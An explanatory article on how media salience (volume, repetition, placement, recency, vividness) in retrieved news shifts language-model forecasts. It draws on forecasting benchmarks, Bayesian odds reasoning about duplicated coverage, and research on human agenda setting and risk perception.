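# How media salience in retrieved context shifts AI forecasts and judgments

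## How does a model use news to make a forecast?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of a future event, and its estimates are usually better if it reads current news first. A search program finds articles and adds them to the model's prompt as retrieved context. News coverage ranges from a single paragraph on some subjects to hundreds of articles and daily updates on others. Media salience is how prominent a subject is in the news, whether through volume, repetition, placement, recency or vividness. Salience becomes a problem if it moves a model's answer further than the information in the articles justifies.

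Suppose someone asks a model whether a finance minister will resign by the end of the month. Without any articles, the model answers 15%. It then reads six articles: two columns saying the minister should go, one report that an opposition leader demands it, and three reports of the same demand in other papers. The model now answers 40%, although no article reports a lost vote, a resignation letter or a successor.

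The move from 15% to 40% could be sound. Editors seldom run six pieces about the resignation of a minister whose job is safe, so the coverage may be evidence of a coming resignation even though no article settles the question. In odds, 15% is 3 to 17 and 40% is 2 to 3, so the move is right if such a batch of articles is nearly four times as likely to appear when a resignation is coming as when the minister will stay. But the move could also be a mistake, because three of the six articles repeat a fourth, and the search was for articles about a resignation, so it would have found a few for almost any minister in trouble.

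News can lead a model to replace a correct forecast with a wrong one. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models up to ten news snippets per question. One question asked whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly said no, with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines from late April and May that called such a rise "likely", it said yes. This case doesn't isolate the effect of prominence, because the headlines also made a claim about the outcome. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports that three small DeepSeek R1 models had trouble recognising news that should not change a forecast.

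### From question to probability

The basic method dates from the GPT-4 period, when Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that turns a question into a probability in a fixed sequence of steps. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) still uses that sequence as representative of deployed forecasters. Media prominence can influence the forecast at nearly every step.

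The model receives a question and its resolution criteria, the rules that determine what counts as yes. For example, one question in the 2024 set was whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before May 1, 2023. To count, the rocket had to leave the pad intact and under its own power. The questions already favor well-known subjects, because people write about things they have heard of. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, deliberately chose events that many people follow. So we probably can't learn much from benchmarks about how models forecast obscure subjects.

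The model then writes search queries. Halawi and colleagues found that queries taken straight from the question missed important considerations, so they also had the model split the question into sub-questions and search for each one. For an election, the direct query looks for polls, while the sub-questions cover campaign finances and the economy. How much an event is discussed affects the results at this step, because a query containing "resignation" returns articles that discuss resignation but not a report on a quiet week at the ministry.

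News services match the queries to articles and rank the results. A heavily covered subject can fill the whole list, often with copies, meaning reports that repeat an earlier one and add no new information. It can also displace the subject the question is about. Karkar and Chopra asked whether applications to MATS, a recurring academic programme, would open in March. Most of the snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also abbreviated MATS, and one model switched to no after correctly answering yes without news. In tests on past events, a live search engine may also rank pages highly because they became prominent after the forecast date. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues rank their news archive using only documents from before that date.

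The system then filters the articles for relevance. To save money, Halawi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate each article from its title and first 250 words. An article with the event in its headline passes easily, but one with the decisive fact in its twentieth paragraph may not. The model also rates each article separately, so the rating doesn't show whether an article repeats a wire story that other articles already cover. Lu and Zhang use a scale from 1 to 6 and keep up to ten articles rated 4 or higher, or in a stricter version at most five rated 5 or higher. Some systems favour new articles at this stage too. Cassi AI's forecaster filters for recency as well as relevance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

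GPT-3.5 then summarized each remaining article, keeping the details relevant to the question. The summaries omit the page layout and headline size that signal importance to a human reader, but they can keep a vivid detail or a claim that appears in every article. Halawi and colleagues tried sorting the summaries by date and by relevance, and fifteen summaries sorted by relevance worked best on their validation questions. Several of those fifteen could cover the same story.

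Forecasting began only at this stage. The researchers prompted the models to give reasons on both sides, weigh them, make a first estimate, and then check it for overconfidence against historical frequencies. The system collected six forecasts, three from GPT-4 under different prompts and three from a version the researchers had trained further on forecasts that beat the human crowd. It combined them with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. Averaging reduces the effect of random errors in individual forecasts, but it cannot remove a bias that all six share because they rely on the same summaries.

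### Systems that search repeatedly

The agentic systems of 2026 let the model choose what to search for. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting agent as a loop in which the model picks an action such as a search, receives the result, updates its working notes, and repeats until it issues a forecast.

Murphy (2026) built an agent that takes at most ten such steps, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. At each step, the model rewrites a short record of its probability, its confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. If a prediction market covers the question, the prompt includes the market price as a starting point. Murphy runs the process five times and averages the results.

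When a model searches repeatedly, prominent coverage can also affect its forecast indirectly, because what the model finds first can shape what it looks for next. In one example from Murphy, all five runs started at 50% but soon diverged as different queries returned different evidence, and the standard deviation between them was 20 percentage points. Repeated search can also correct errors. In *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), several agents search separately and then pass their forecasts to a supervisor model, which looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. Useful searches at that stage often look up a historical frequency or check an agent's claim. The system then applies a statistical correction.

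The agents vary a lot in how much they read. Wang and colleagues allowed eight current models up to 100 tool calls per question, and the models that opened more pages tended to gain more from retrieval. Claude Opus 5.5 opened less than one page per question on average, so its forecasts presumably relied on the excerpts in the search results, which show only the beginning of archived articles.

None of these designs reliably determines how much weight to give an article. Murphy's update resembles Bayesian reasoning, in which new evidence revises a prior probability, but the model writes down the new probability without calculating it. Murphy also tried doing the arithmetic explicitly, with the model estimating how strongly each piece of evidence favoured yes over no, and the forecasts became less accurate.

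### How to score a probability

A single forecast of 40% is hard to call wrong, because it is consistent with the event happening or not happening. Judging a model's forecasts requires a set of questions and something to compare them against.

The simplest comparison is the base rate, the share of comparable cases in which the event happened. Of the 500 resolved questions Lu and Zhang used, 15% resolved yes. Choosing the comparable cases takes judgment. Ministers resign less often in an ordinary month than when opponents are demanding it, so a forecaster who switches from the first set of cases to the second has good reason to raise the probability.

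The Brier score measures accuracy. It is the mean of (p − o)² over all questions, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are three invented questions, with forecasts from before and after the model read the news:

| Question | Outcome | Before news | Squared error | After news | Squared error |
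|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the minister resign? | No (0) | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
| Will the central bank cut rates? | Yes (1) | 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.90 | 0.0100 |
| Will parliament ratify the treaty? | No (0) | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.091 | | 0.070 |

The news improved the average score but made the forecast about the minister much worse. A model can therefore score better overall while overreacting to coverage on some questions.

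Always forecasting the base rate is hard to beat on this measure. A constant forecast of 15% on Lu and Zhang's questions scores 0.127, better than every forecaster they built from small open models, with or without news. A constant 40% would have scored 0.19. Many recent results use the Brier Index instead, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so 100 is perfect and a constant 50% scores 50. On this index, the two columns in the table score about 70 and 74.

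Calibration is a separate measure of how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a model assigns a 40% chance to each of a hundred events, about forty should happen. Wang and colleagues measured calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored within one point of each other on the Brier Index, but the average gap was about 6 percentage points for Astra and 11 for Opus. If heavy coverage inflated forecasts generally, calibration would worsen because too few of the events given a 40% chance would happen.

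### How well the best systems forecast, and who uses them

By late 2026 the best systems were about level with the best people on standard questions. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on December 1 that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance easily explains (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Only the top bots were level with the professionals, since a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08 points. Four of the ten professionals also finished above every individual bot.

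Results from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, are similar. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, found systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute lists it among its own caveats, but the Metaculus comparison used forecasts made by people and bots in the same season and had a similar result.

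Markets are harder to beat. Many ForecastBench entries receive the market price in their input, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Including the price also makes it hard to see what the news contributed. Wang and colleagues withheld prices from their agents, and the leading agents still roughly matched the market on 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket. Without retrieval, every model did worse than the market.

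So far, the money in AI forecasting is mostly in trading. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met two startup founders. One reported turning $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and the other reported beating the stock market by 25%. Xu and colleagues also cover applications in weather, health, energy and business operations, though many of those systems rely mainly on numerical series and less on news. Specialised systems may not keep their lead for long, since Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind.

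### Judgments other than forecasts

Forecasting is the easiest of these uses to check because the outcome eventually becomes known. Models also use retrieved text to judge whether a claim is true. In that case the fact already exists, so a researcher can score the answer immediately if someone has independently established it. Frequent repetition of a claim poses a slightly different risk here, because the model may mistake it for confirmation.

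Rating a document's relevance to a question doesn't involve estimating a probability. These ratings are usually judged against human ratings, and a document can be highly relevant but false. Relevance ratings still matter for forecasts because the relevance filter rates every article before the forecasting model sees any of them.

An estimate of the size of a risk combines the chance of a harm with its severity. Researchers can sometimes compare a model's estimate with a statistical record, such as deaths by cause. Often there is no such record, and a single year without a flood does not show that an estimated 2% chance of one was too high.

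## When is the amount of coverage itself evidence?

Six articles about a minister's possible resignation should raise a forecast that the minister will resign only to the extent that such coverage is more common before a resignation than when the minister's job is safe. Any larger increase is an error. Other things besides prominence change when a model reads more news, so a researcher has to separate their effects before attributing the error to prominence.

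Volume, the number of articles on a subject, is one component of media salience. Repetition is how often the same claim recurs, whether in one article or across several. Placement is where a story appears, such as on the front page or at the top of a broadcast. Recency is how recent the coverage is. Vividness is how concrete and striking the coverage is, so a photograph of a crowd is more vivid than a sentence giving its size. These components can vary separately. For example, a scandal may get one large front-page story while a trade dispute gets forty short items on the inside pages.

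Media salience is distinct from relevance, source credibility, framing and false content. A profile of a minister's childhood can lead every newspaper and have almost no bearing on whether the minister resigns. Source credibility is how far a reader should trust an account, and an obscure newsletter with a contact in the cabinet may deserve more trust than ten national papers without one. Framing is the choice of which aspects to stress, so "minister clings on" and "minister keeps prime minister's backing" can describe the same day at the same length. False content, such as a forged resignation letter, could move a forecast even if only one website printed it.

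Research on agenda setting, the influence of media attention on what the public considers important, has a similar distinction. Kiousis and McCombs (2004) separate object salience, the prominence of a subject, from attribute salience, the prominence of particular features of that subject. Media salience is object salience, while attribute salience is closer to framing.

### The salience effect and the odds

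The evidential content of a document is what it should tell a rational reader about the question, including what the reader can infer from the fact that someone published it. The salience effect is the change in a model's answer when prominence changes and evidential content does not. Suppose a model gives a probability of p₁ after reading one report and p₂ after reading the same report along with four copies. If the copies add no evidence, the salience effect is

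log(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − log(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

For a rational reader, this would be zero. The comparison is useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct forecast. Testing only whether the model's forecast moved too far after it read the news would require working out how far the forecast should have moved, and the result would also include unrelated mistakes, such as a misread date.

The formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because of how evidence combines. Bayes' rule has a simple form in odds:

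odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event will not. Updating on the observation multiplies the odds by this ratio, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, but the change in probability depends on the starting forecast. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 always adds 0.69 to the log-odds, while it raises a forecast of 5% by less than 5 percentage points and a forecast of 50% by almost 17.

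Suppose that 5% of ministers in comparable trouble resign within a month. The press discusses a possible resignation in 60% of cases where the minister resigns and 30% of cases where the minister stays. The likelihood ratio of such coverage is 60/30, or 2, so it doubles the odds of resignation from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 9.5%. Out of 1,000 ministers, 50 resign and 30 of those get coverage, while 950 stay and 285 of those get coverage. So 30 of the 315 covered ministers resign, which is also about 9.5%.

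If five outlets carry the story and a reader treats each as a separate signal, the reader doubles the odds five times:

| What the reader takes the coverage to be | Odds multiplied by | Resulting odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence at all | 1 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report and four uninformative copies | 2 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| One report and four slightly informative copies | 2.5 | 2.5 to 19 | 11.6% |
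| Five independent reports | 32 | 32 to 19 | 63% |

If a model answered 9.5% after reading one report and 63% after reading five copies of it, the salience effect would be 2.77 in log-odds. The model would have multiplied the odds by 16, even though the extra copies added no evidence.

The 63% would be correct if the five reports were independent. The reporters would have to gather the information separately, and, for a given outcome, one report could not make another more likely. Five reporters with different sources in the cabinet might come close, but five who heard the same story from the same aide would not.

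The third row accounts for the fact that an editor chose to run each copy. Suppose four other papers pick up the original story in 50% of cases where the minister goes and 40% of cases where the minister stays, perhaps because some editors phone to check it first. The pickup then has its own likelihood ratio of 1.25, and the forecast should rise a little further, to 11.6%.

In an experiment, a researcher who pastes four duplicates of an article into a prompt knows that they add no evidence, but the prompt may not show this. If the duplicates appear under the names of four other newspapers, they are some evidence that four more editors chose the story. A small rise in the model's forecast would then be reasonable, but a rise to 63% would not.

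### Why an editor's choice carries information

Newspapers can't print everything, so what they print depends on what happened. Nimark (2013), in *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles*, contrasts news with official statistics. A statistical office publishes the inflation rate on schedule whatever the number is, so the fact that it published a figure has a likelihood ratio of 1. The paper's title comes from the newsroom saying that a man biting a dog is news and a dog biting a man is not, because news outlets prefer to report unusual events.

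Nimark applies the odds form of Bayes' rule to the existence of a report, comparing an unusual outcome with a common one:

odds of the unusual outcome after a report = odds before it × (chance of a report if the outcome is unusual ÷ chance of a report if it is common)

If outlets are more likely to report the unusual outcome, the ratio in brackets is greater than 1, and a reader who knows only that a report exists should shift some probability towards that outcome.

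Nimark's example is the Movers segment on Bloomberg Television, which features the stocks with the largest price changes of the day. A viewer who catches a company's name and misses the rest should expect a big move but can't tell in which direction. Coverage can therefore raise a rational forecaster's probabilities of both a large gain and a large loss, while the probability that the shares end the month higher may stay roughly the same. Nimark also shows that a sufficiently vague report can leave a rational reader more uncertain than no report would.

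The number of different outlets that carry a story is itself evidence. Nimark and Pitschner (2016), in *Delegated Information Choice*, sorted 14,817 newspaper articles into ten topics. The articles came from the front pages and section fronts of 17 US newspapers, from August to October of 2001 and of 2008. The papers emphasized different topics. The Wall Street Journal, for example, gave the financial crisis more than twice the average paper's coverage. But after the September 11 attacks, the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy and the failure of the first bailout bill, the papers converged on the same leading topic. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to a banking story on the front page of a local paper in Maine than to another one in the Journal.

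However, convergence is a better sign of importance than of surprise. The newspapers also converged during the 2008 party conventions, which had been scheduled months ahead. Nimark and Pitschner chose periods that contained major events, so their data show that big events produce uniform coverage. The likelihood ratio can't be calculated from these data alone, because it also depends on how often coverage becomes uniform when nothing much has happened.

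In *What is Newsworthy?* (2024), Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues propose a measure of how much coverage an event deserves. In their model, an outlet that wants to help its audience reports a fact if people would otherwise act on a badly wrong expectation and if the airtime has no better use. A report is therefore more likely the further the outcome is from what people expected. They measure that distance with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the squared error behind the Brier score from yes-or-no questions to quantities such as rainfall.

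The measure fits American evening news from 1968 to 2013 fairly well. Broadcasts were more likely to report on the stock market, unemployment, rain or war deaths when the outcome was further from what a statistical model would have predicted. A large market move drew less coverage in a volatile period than in a calm one, so the same amount of coverage suggests a bigger move when people expected volatility.

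### Surprise is a poor guide to frequency

The news media's preference for surprising events makes coverage useful for detecting a particular event but misleading about how often such events occur. Suppose a newspaper reports 90% of large factory closures and 1% of small factory expansions. A reader who sees nine stories about closures and one about an expansion might conclude that closures are nine times as common. Dividing the number of stories of each type by the share of those events that the newspaper reports gives about ten closures and a hundred expansions.

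Ciccone and Rusche (2025), in *Reporting Big News, Missing the Big Picture?*, examined stock market coverage in 1,846 editions of Germany's most-watched nightly news from 2017 to 2024. The DAX, the main German share index, rose by about 4 points on an average day. It fell by about 10 points on average on days when the programme's live report from the stock exchange mentioned the day's change, and rose by about 10 on the other days. Someone who learned about the index only from this programme would have thought it was falling, though it gained 78% over the period.

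About half of this gap came from a preference for bad news. When Ciccone and Rusche simulated a newsroom that treats rises and falls of the same size alike, the difference between reported and unreported days shrank from about 20 points to about 10. The other half remains because the largest daily moves are more often falls, while the index gains ground through many small rises that go unreported.

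*Supplemental Appendix for What is Newsworthy?*, by Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in television coverage of unemployment. Broadcasts were 5.4 percentage points more likely to report the unemployment rate when it had risen. But large rises are more common than large falls, and when the researchers controlled for surprise, the difference dropped to 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Broadcasts were also 10 points more likely to report American deaths in Iraq than in Afghanistan, but deaths in Iraq were harder to predict, and the same control removed the gap.

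Preference for bad news therefore varies by subject, so a forecaster can't correct for it with a single discount. It is safer to take the base rate from a record that does not depend on newsworthiness, such as a list of all ministers and their dates in office, and use the coverage only to update that rate.

### When the press is silent

If coverage is evidence for an event, the absence of coverage must be evidence against the event. In the minister's case, the press is silent in 40% of the cases where the minister leaves and 70% of those where the minister stays. The likelihood ratio of silence is 40/70, or 0.57, so a forecast of 5% should fall to 2.9%.

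A lack of coverage is sometimes conclusive evidence. Nimark and Pitschner point out that a reader who finds no report of a stock market crash in the Wall Street Journal can conclude that no crash has happened, because the paper would certainly have reported one. An outlet's choice of what to cover can also affect the share prices of firms it leaves out. Martineau and Mondria find this in *News Selection and Asset Pricing Implications*, where they model an outlet that covers the firm investors are most uncertain about.

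For most subjects, though, silence is weak evidence. Suppose the press covers only 2% of the cases where an official resigns and 1% of the others. Coverage still has a likelihood ratio of 2, as before, but silence now has a ratio of 98/99, so it barely changes a 5% forecast. Armona and colleagues prove a general version of this point and find that in their television data, allowing for what viewers could infer from silence makes little difference. The main exception is when the stock market is very volatile, because broadcasts then report on it so often that silence indicates a quiet day.

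When a language model's search returns nothing, the press may not have covered the event or the search may have failed, as when Karkar and Chopra's query about an academic programme returned articles about a trucking show. The lack of results can count as evidence only if the model has information about which outlets the search covered and reason to expect that the query would have found a report.

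Prominence and evidence are also hard to separate when there is no coverage. Removing the only article about a crash makes the crash less prominent but also removes the evidence, so a resulting drop in the forecast doesn't show a salience effect.

### Rumours before an announcement

A single story about a takeover rumour can be considerable evidence that an offer will follow, but copies of the story add little. *Rumors, accuracy and the M&A beat* (Roush, 2014) summarizes a study of 2,142 articles about 501 takeover rumours published between 2000 and 2011. Within a year, 167 of the rumoured targets (one in three) had received an official offer, far more than the share of all companies that receive one in a given year.

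If that share is 4%, the odds are 1 to 24 before a rumour and 1 to 2 after it. This gives a likelihood ratio of 12, so ignoring rumours would be a serious mistake. But rumours in the study produced more than four articles each on average. A reader who applied the ratio separately to four articles would reach a probability of 99.9%, when the true frequency is 33%.

The content of the articles is a better guide than their number. *Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) found that articles about rumours that proved accurate were more likely to name a price, discuss possible bidders and describe negotiations as advanced. The less accurate stories tended to feature well-known firms with broad appeal to readers. Newspapers may need less evidence to print a rumour about a famous company. If so, four articles about a famous company should count for less than four about a little-known manufacturer.

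The normal amount of coverage also depends on the kind of story. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, grouped 4.57 million articles about US stocks into running stories. Even after they removed duplicates, 55% of the articles were follow-ups to earlier coverage. Stories about mergers and acquisitions lasted 12.9 trading days on average, compared with 0.9 for product launches, so two weeks of articles would be normal for a merger but very unusual for a product launch.

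In the same study, 94% of the 18,618 events flagged as rumours were followed within 60 trading days by a non-rumour event of the same type for the same company. The later event only had to fall in the same category, so it could be a denial or an unrelated deal, and the figure doesn't mean that 94% of the rumours were true. Prominent subjects keep generating news, and some of it will look like confirmation to a model that matches on topic.

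### When coverage helps cause the event

The idea that extra copies of a story add no evidence is hardest to defend for bank runs. Depositors may withdraw their money because they expect others to, even if they believe the bank is sound. *News Media and Delegated Information Choice* (Nimark and Pitschner, 2017) lists bank runs among the situations where public information has a disproportionate influence, because people use it to predict what others will do. In the paper's model, readers respond more strongly to a story when they think others are more likely to have seen it.

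When five newspapers print the same wire story about a bank's losses, the four extra copies add no information about the losses, but they reach more depositors and so make a run more likely. The extra copies should therefore hardly change a forecast of whether the bank is solvent, but they should raise the estimated probability that depositors will withdraw a tenth of their money this week. A front-page story should raise that probability more than one on an inside page. Nimark and Pitschner (2019), in *News media and delegated information choice*, prove that even a story in every outlet becomes common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) only if every outlet treats it as maximally newsworthy.

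The definition of the salience effect still works here, because how widely the story has spread is part of the evidence about a bank run. Extra copies count as evidence only if they exist in the world and not just in the prompt. If a search program returns the same page five times, no additional depositor has read it, so the forecast should not change on either question.

Questions about whether a company will mention a subject are similar. One example is whether a retailer's chief executive will say "tariffs" on the next earnings call. Analysts ask about what they have been reading, and executives prepare for those questions, so heavy coverage of tariffs makes the word more likely even if the articles contain no new facts. The volume of coverage measures something close to the cause, and reprinted articles count because they reach more of the people who will be on the call. A model can still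 overreact to the coverage. If the executive has used the word on each of the last eight calls, the probability was already close to 100%, and if the retailer makes everything it sells domestically, a month of headlines about tariffs may matter very little.

### How large the response should be

A model that never responded to the volume of coverage would have no salience effect, but it would also discard evidence, so zero response is the wrong standard. How much accuracy a forecaster loses by ignoring coverage varies a great deal. In the minister example, coverage is such weak evidence that ignoring it does almost no harm, while counting copies as independent reports does a lot. A forecaster who always says 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475. One who says 9.5% after coverage and 2.9% after silence scores 0.0466, which is hardly better. One who treats every covered case as five independent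 reports, and so says 63%, scores 0.136.

With takeover rumours, counting copies is still the worst mistake, but ignoring the rumour now also makes the forecast noticeably worse. Across the 501 rumoured targets, a forecaster who said 33% would score 0.22, and one who stuck to the assumed 4% would score 0.31. A forecaster who treated each copy as separate evidence and reached 99.9% would score 0.67.

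How far a forecast should move in response to coverage depends on the likelihood ratio, and estimating that ratio takes data on events that did not happen as well as on those that did. Most famous resignations followed heavy coverage, but looking back over them gives only the 60% in the example. The 30% has to come from ministers who were in the papers for a week and kept their jobs, and they are much harder to find because the press soon stopped writing about them.

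## What does research on human audiences show?

Most research on news audiences measures how important people think a subject is. Far less measures how common or likely they think something is, which is the judgment a forecast requires. Heavy coverage could plausibly affect both, but evidence that it affects perceived importance doesn't establish whether it affects perceived probability.

### Which issues seem important

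Research on agenda setting began with a study of 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not committed to a candidate during the 1968 presidential campaign. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the study in 1972, and *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009) describes it. McCombs and Shaw asked the voters to name the two or three main things the government should do something about. They also measured the space, time and prominence each issue received in four local newspapers, the New York Times, Time, Newsweek, and the NBC and CBS evening news. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the media's ranking almost perfectly.

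McCombs and Shaw concluded that the coverage shaped the voters' priorities. But the rankings would also match if editors covered what their readers already cared about, or if a war put the same issue at the top of both lists. The study compared the rankings at only one time, so it couldn't show which changed first. It also treated the voters as a group, so it couldn't show that the people who saw the most coverage of an issue were the ones who worried about it.

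In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs reports that more than 300 later studies documented the same influence, and that most of the correlations were 0.5 or higher. Some of these correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they are based on very few issues. In Pamplona in 1995, coverage of six concerns on local television news correlated at 0.66 with residents' ranking of them, but two unrelated rankings of six items match at least that well about 9% of the time.

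Rising concern about crime in Texas is harder to explain by real-world events. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, report that the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate fell. Over two and a half years, public concern correlated with the pattern of crime coverage in Texas newspapers at 0.70. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.78, for stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person, so the framing of stories may have contributed as well as their volume.

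The influence of coverage also has limits. McCombs gives the example of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which American news outlets covered relentlessly without persuading most of the public that it mattered to the president's performance. Coverage tends to affect people most when they find a subject relevant and feel unsure about it.

### Experiments with altered newscasts

Surveys are a poor way to establish whether following the news changes people's opinions. Bartels (1993), in *Messages received*, warns that people's reports of how much news they follow can be biased in ways that create artificial correlations with their opinions. Experiments avoid this problem, although watching television in a laboratory may differ from watching it at home.

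In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch the news for four days. The researchers had cut some stories and inserted others from an archive, but the participants believed they were seeing recordings of the previous evening's broadcast. Everyone answered a questionnaire the day before the first broadcast and another the day after the last.

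In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, 18 minutes in all, and 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second in importance among eight national problems for those who saw the stories, and its rank didn't change for the others. In the second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second in a group of 14 who saw stories about it, and defence rose from sixth to fourth in a group of 15 who saw stories about defence. A third group saw eight stories about inflation and didn't become more concerned about it, but there was little room for an increase because participants already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20 on average.

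These experiments show that the newscasts caused the change, but they don't separate the effect of prominence from the effect of what the stories said. The defence stories reported ageing equipment, poorly educated recruits and Soviet superiority in tanks. Someone who learned these things from even a single short report might sensibly have become more worried about defence.

Participants who recalled more of the stories were no more likely to have raised their rating of the problem, so memory for the stories did not explain the effect. Participants who mentally argued with the news changed their ratings less, and they tended to know more about politics. One viewer dismissed a report on toxic waste because the reporter had admitted there was no evidence linking the waste to lung disease.

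Iyengar and colleagues also tested priming, in which coverage changes the considerations people use to evaluate something. They asked participants to rate President Carter's handling of specific problems and his performance overall. In the second experiment, after adjusting for party, the correlation between the defence rating and the overall rating was 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among the rest. The correlations were 0.63 and 0.42 for pollution, and 0.63 and 0.39 for inflation. The inflation stories appear to have changed how people judged Carter without making inflation seem more important. All these correlations are imprecise because the groups had only about 15 people each. In the first experiment, the result for Carter's competence was the opposite of what priming predicts.

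### Coverage and the severity of disasters

More serious events usually get more news coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of seriousness. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, separated them by using unrelated events that compete for airtime. They studied the US government's response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. An earthquake during the Olympic Games tends to get less coverage than an equally severe earthquake in a quiet week, although the Games don't affect how much help the victims need. Disasters that coincided with such events were less likely to receive American relief. Eisensee and Strömberg argue that reduced coverage is the only plausible explanation.

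This comes much closer than the newscast experiments to changing prominence alone, though officials may still know less about a disaster that the news has neglected. The outcome is also a decision to send aid, and an official with an accurate estimate of the death toll could still respond to what voters have seen on television.

In the finance minister example, a newspaper reader who has seen a week of headlines might call the scandal the country's biggest problem, which is agenda setting. The reader might also start to judge the prime minister mainly by how the government handles it, which is priming. The reader could do both without thinking the minister is more likely to resign this month. Priming could affect a forecast indirectly, for instance if heavy coverage led someone to give the scandal too much weight in predicting an election, but the experiments with Carter didn't measure forecasts.

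### Estimating causes of death

The availability heuristic explains how news coverage could distort people's probability estimates. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This works well when memory is a fair sample of the world, but someone who remembers mostly what was on the news will overestimate how common events are when they get disproportionate coverage.

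In the best-known study, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. According to a review of their results in *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024), participants seemed to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, and to underestimate deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes, stroke and asthma. A local newspaper's coverage showed a similar pattern. It reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide and gave it 15 times as much space, although homicide killed 23% fewer people.

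Textbooks have repeated the conclusion ever since, but Lichtenstein and colleagues reached it by drawing a line through the estimates and looking at which causes fell above or below it. They never tested statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed. Pachur screened 816 articles and found only two replications, one from Germany and one from Switzerland, that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for most of the same causes.

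To compare the three datasets, Pachur put the causes in order by actual deaths, by coverage and by people's estimates, and converted each position into a relative rank:

relative rank = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of causes and r is a cause's position, counting up from the lowest. Suppose a cause is 11th of 41 in actual deaths, 31st in coverage and 13th in people's estimates. Its relative ranks are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.30. The media distortion is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, and the distortion in people's estimates is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05.

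Pachur then tested whether the distortions were larger for more dramatic causes, using drama ratings from 250 people and adjusting for how common each cause really was. The table gives the results as Bayes factors, which here are the likelihood of the data under a model in which drama makes a difference, divided by their likelihood under a model in which it doesn't. Values above 1 favour a difference and values below 1 count against it.

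| Dataset | People giving estimates | Bayes factor for coverage | Bayes factor for people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 28,120 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 62 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 19,907 | 0.07 |

Coverage favoured dramatic causes in all three countries, although the German evidence was weak (a Bayes factor of 1.9) when Pachur simply divided the causes into dramatic and undramatic. People's estimates showed the same bias only in the original American data. Across the three datasets, being dramatic moved a cause up about ten places out of 41 in coverage, but only about one place in people's estimates, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

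The evidence against the textbook story is weaker than these three datasets suggest. Pachur also found eight datasets that recorded people's estimates but not media coverage. With all 11 combined, the Bayes factors for the two measures of drama were 0.40 and 0.67, which is inconclusive. People's estimates shifted by about two places out of 41. Comparing ranks also misses errors that don't change the order of the causes. If people thought homicide killed ten times as many people as it does, but still ranked it between the same two causes, the method would show no distortion.

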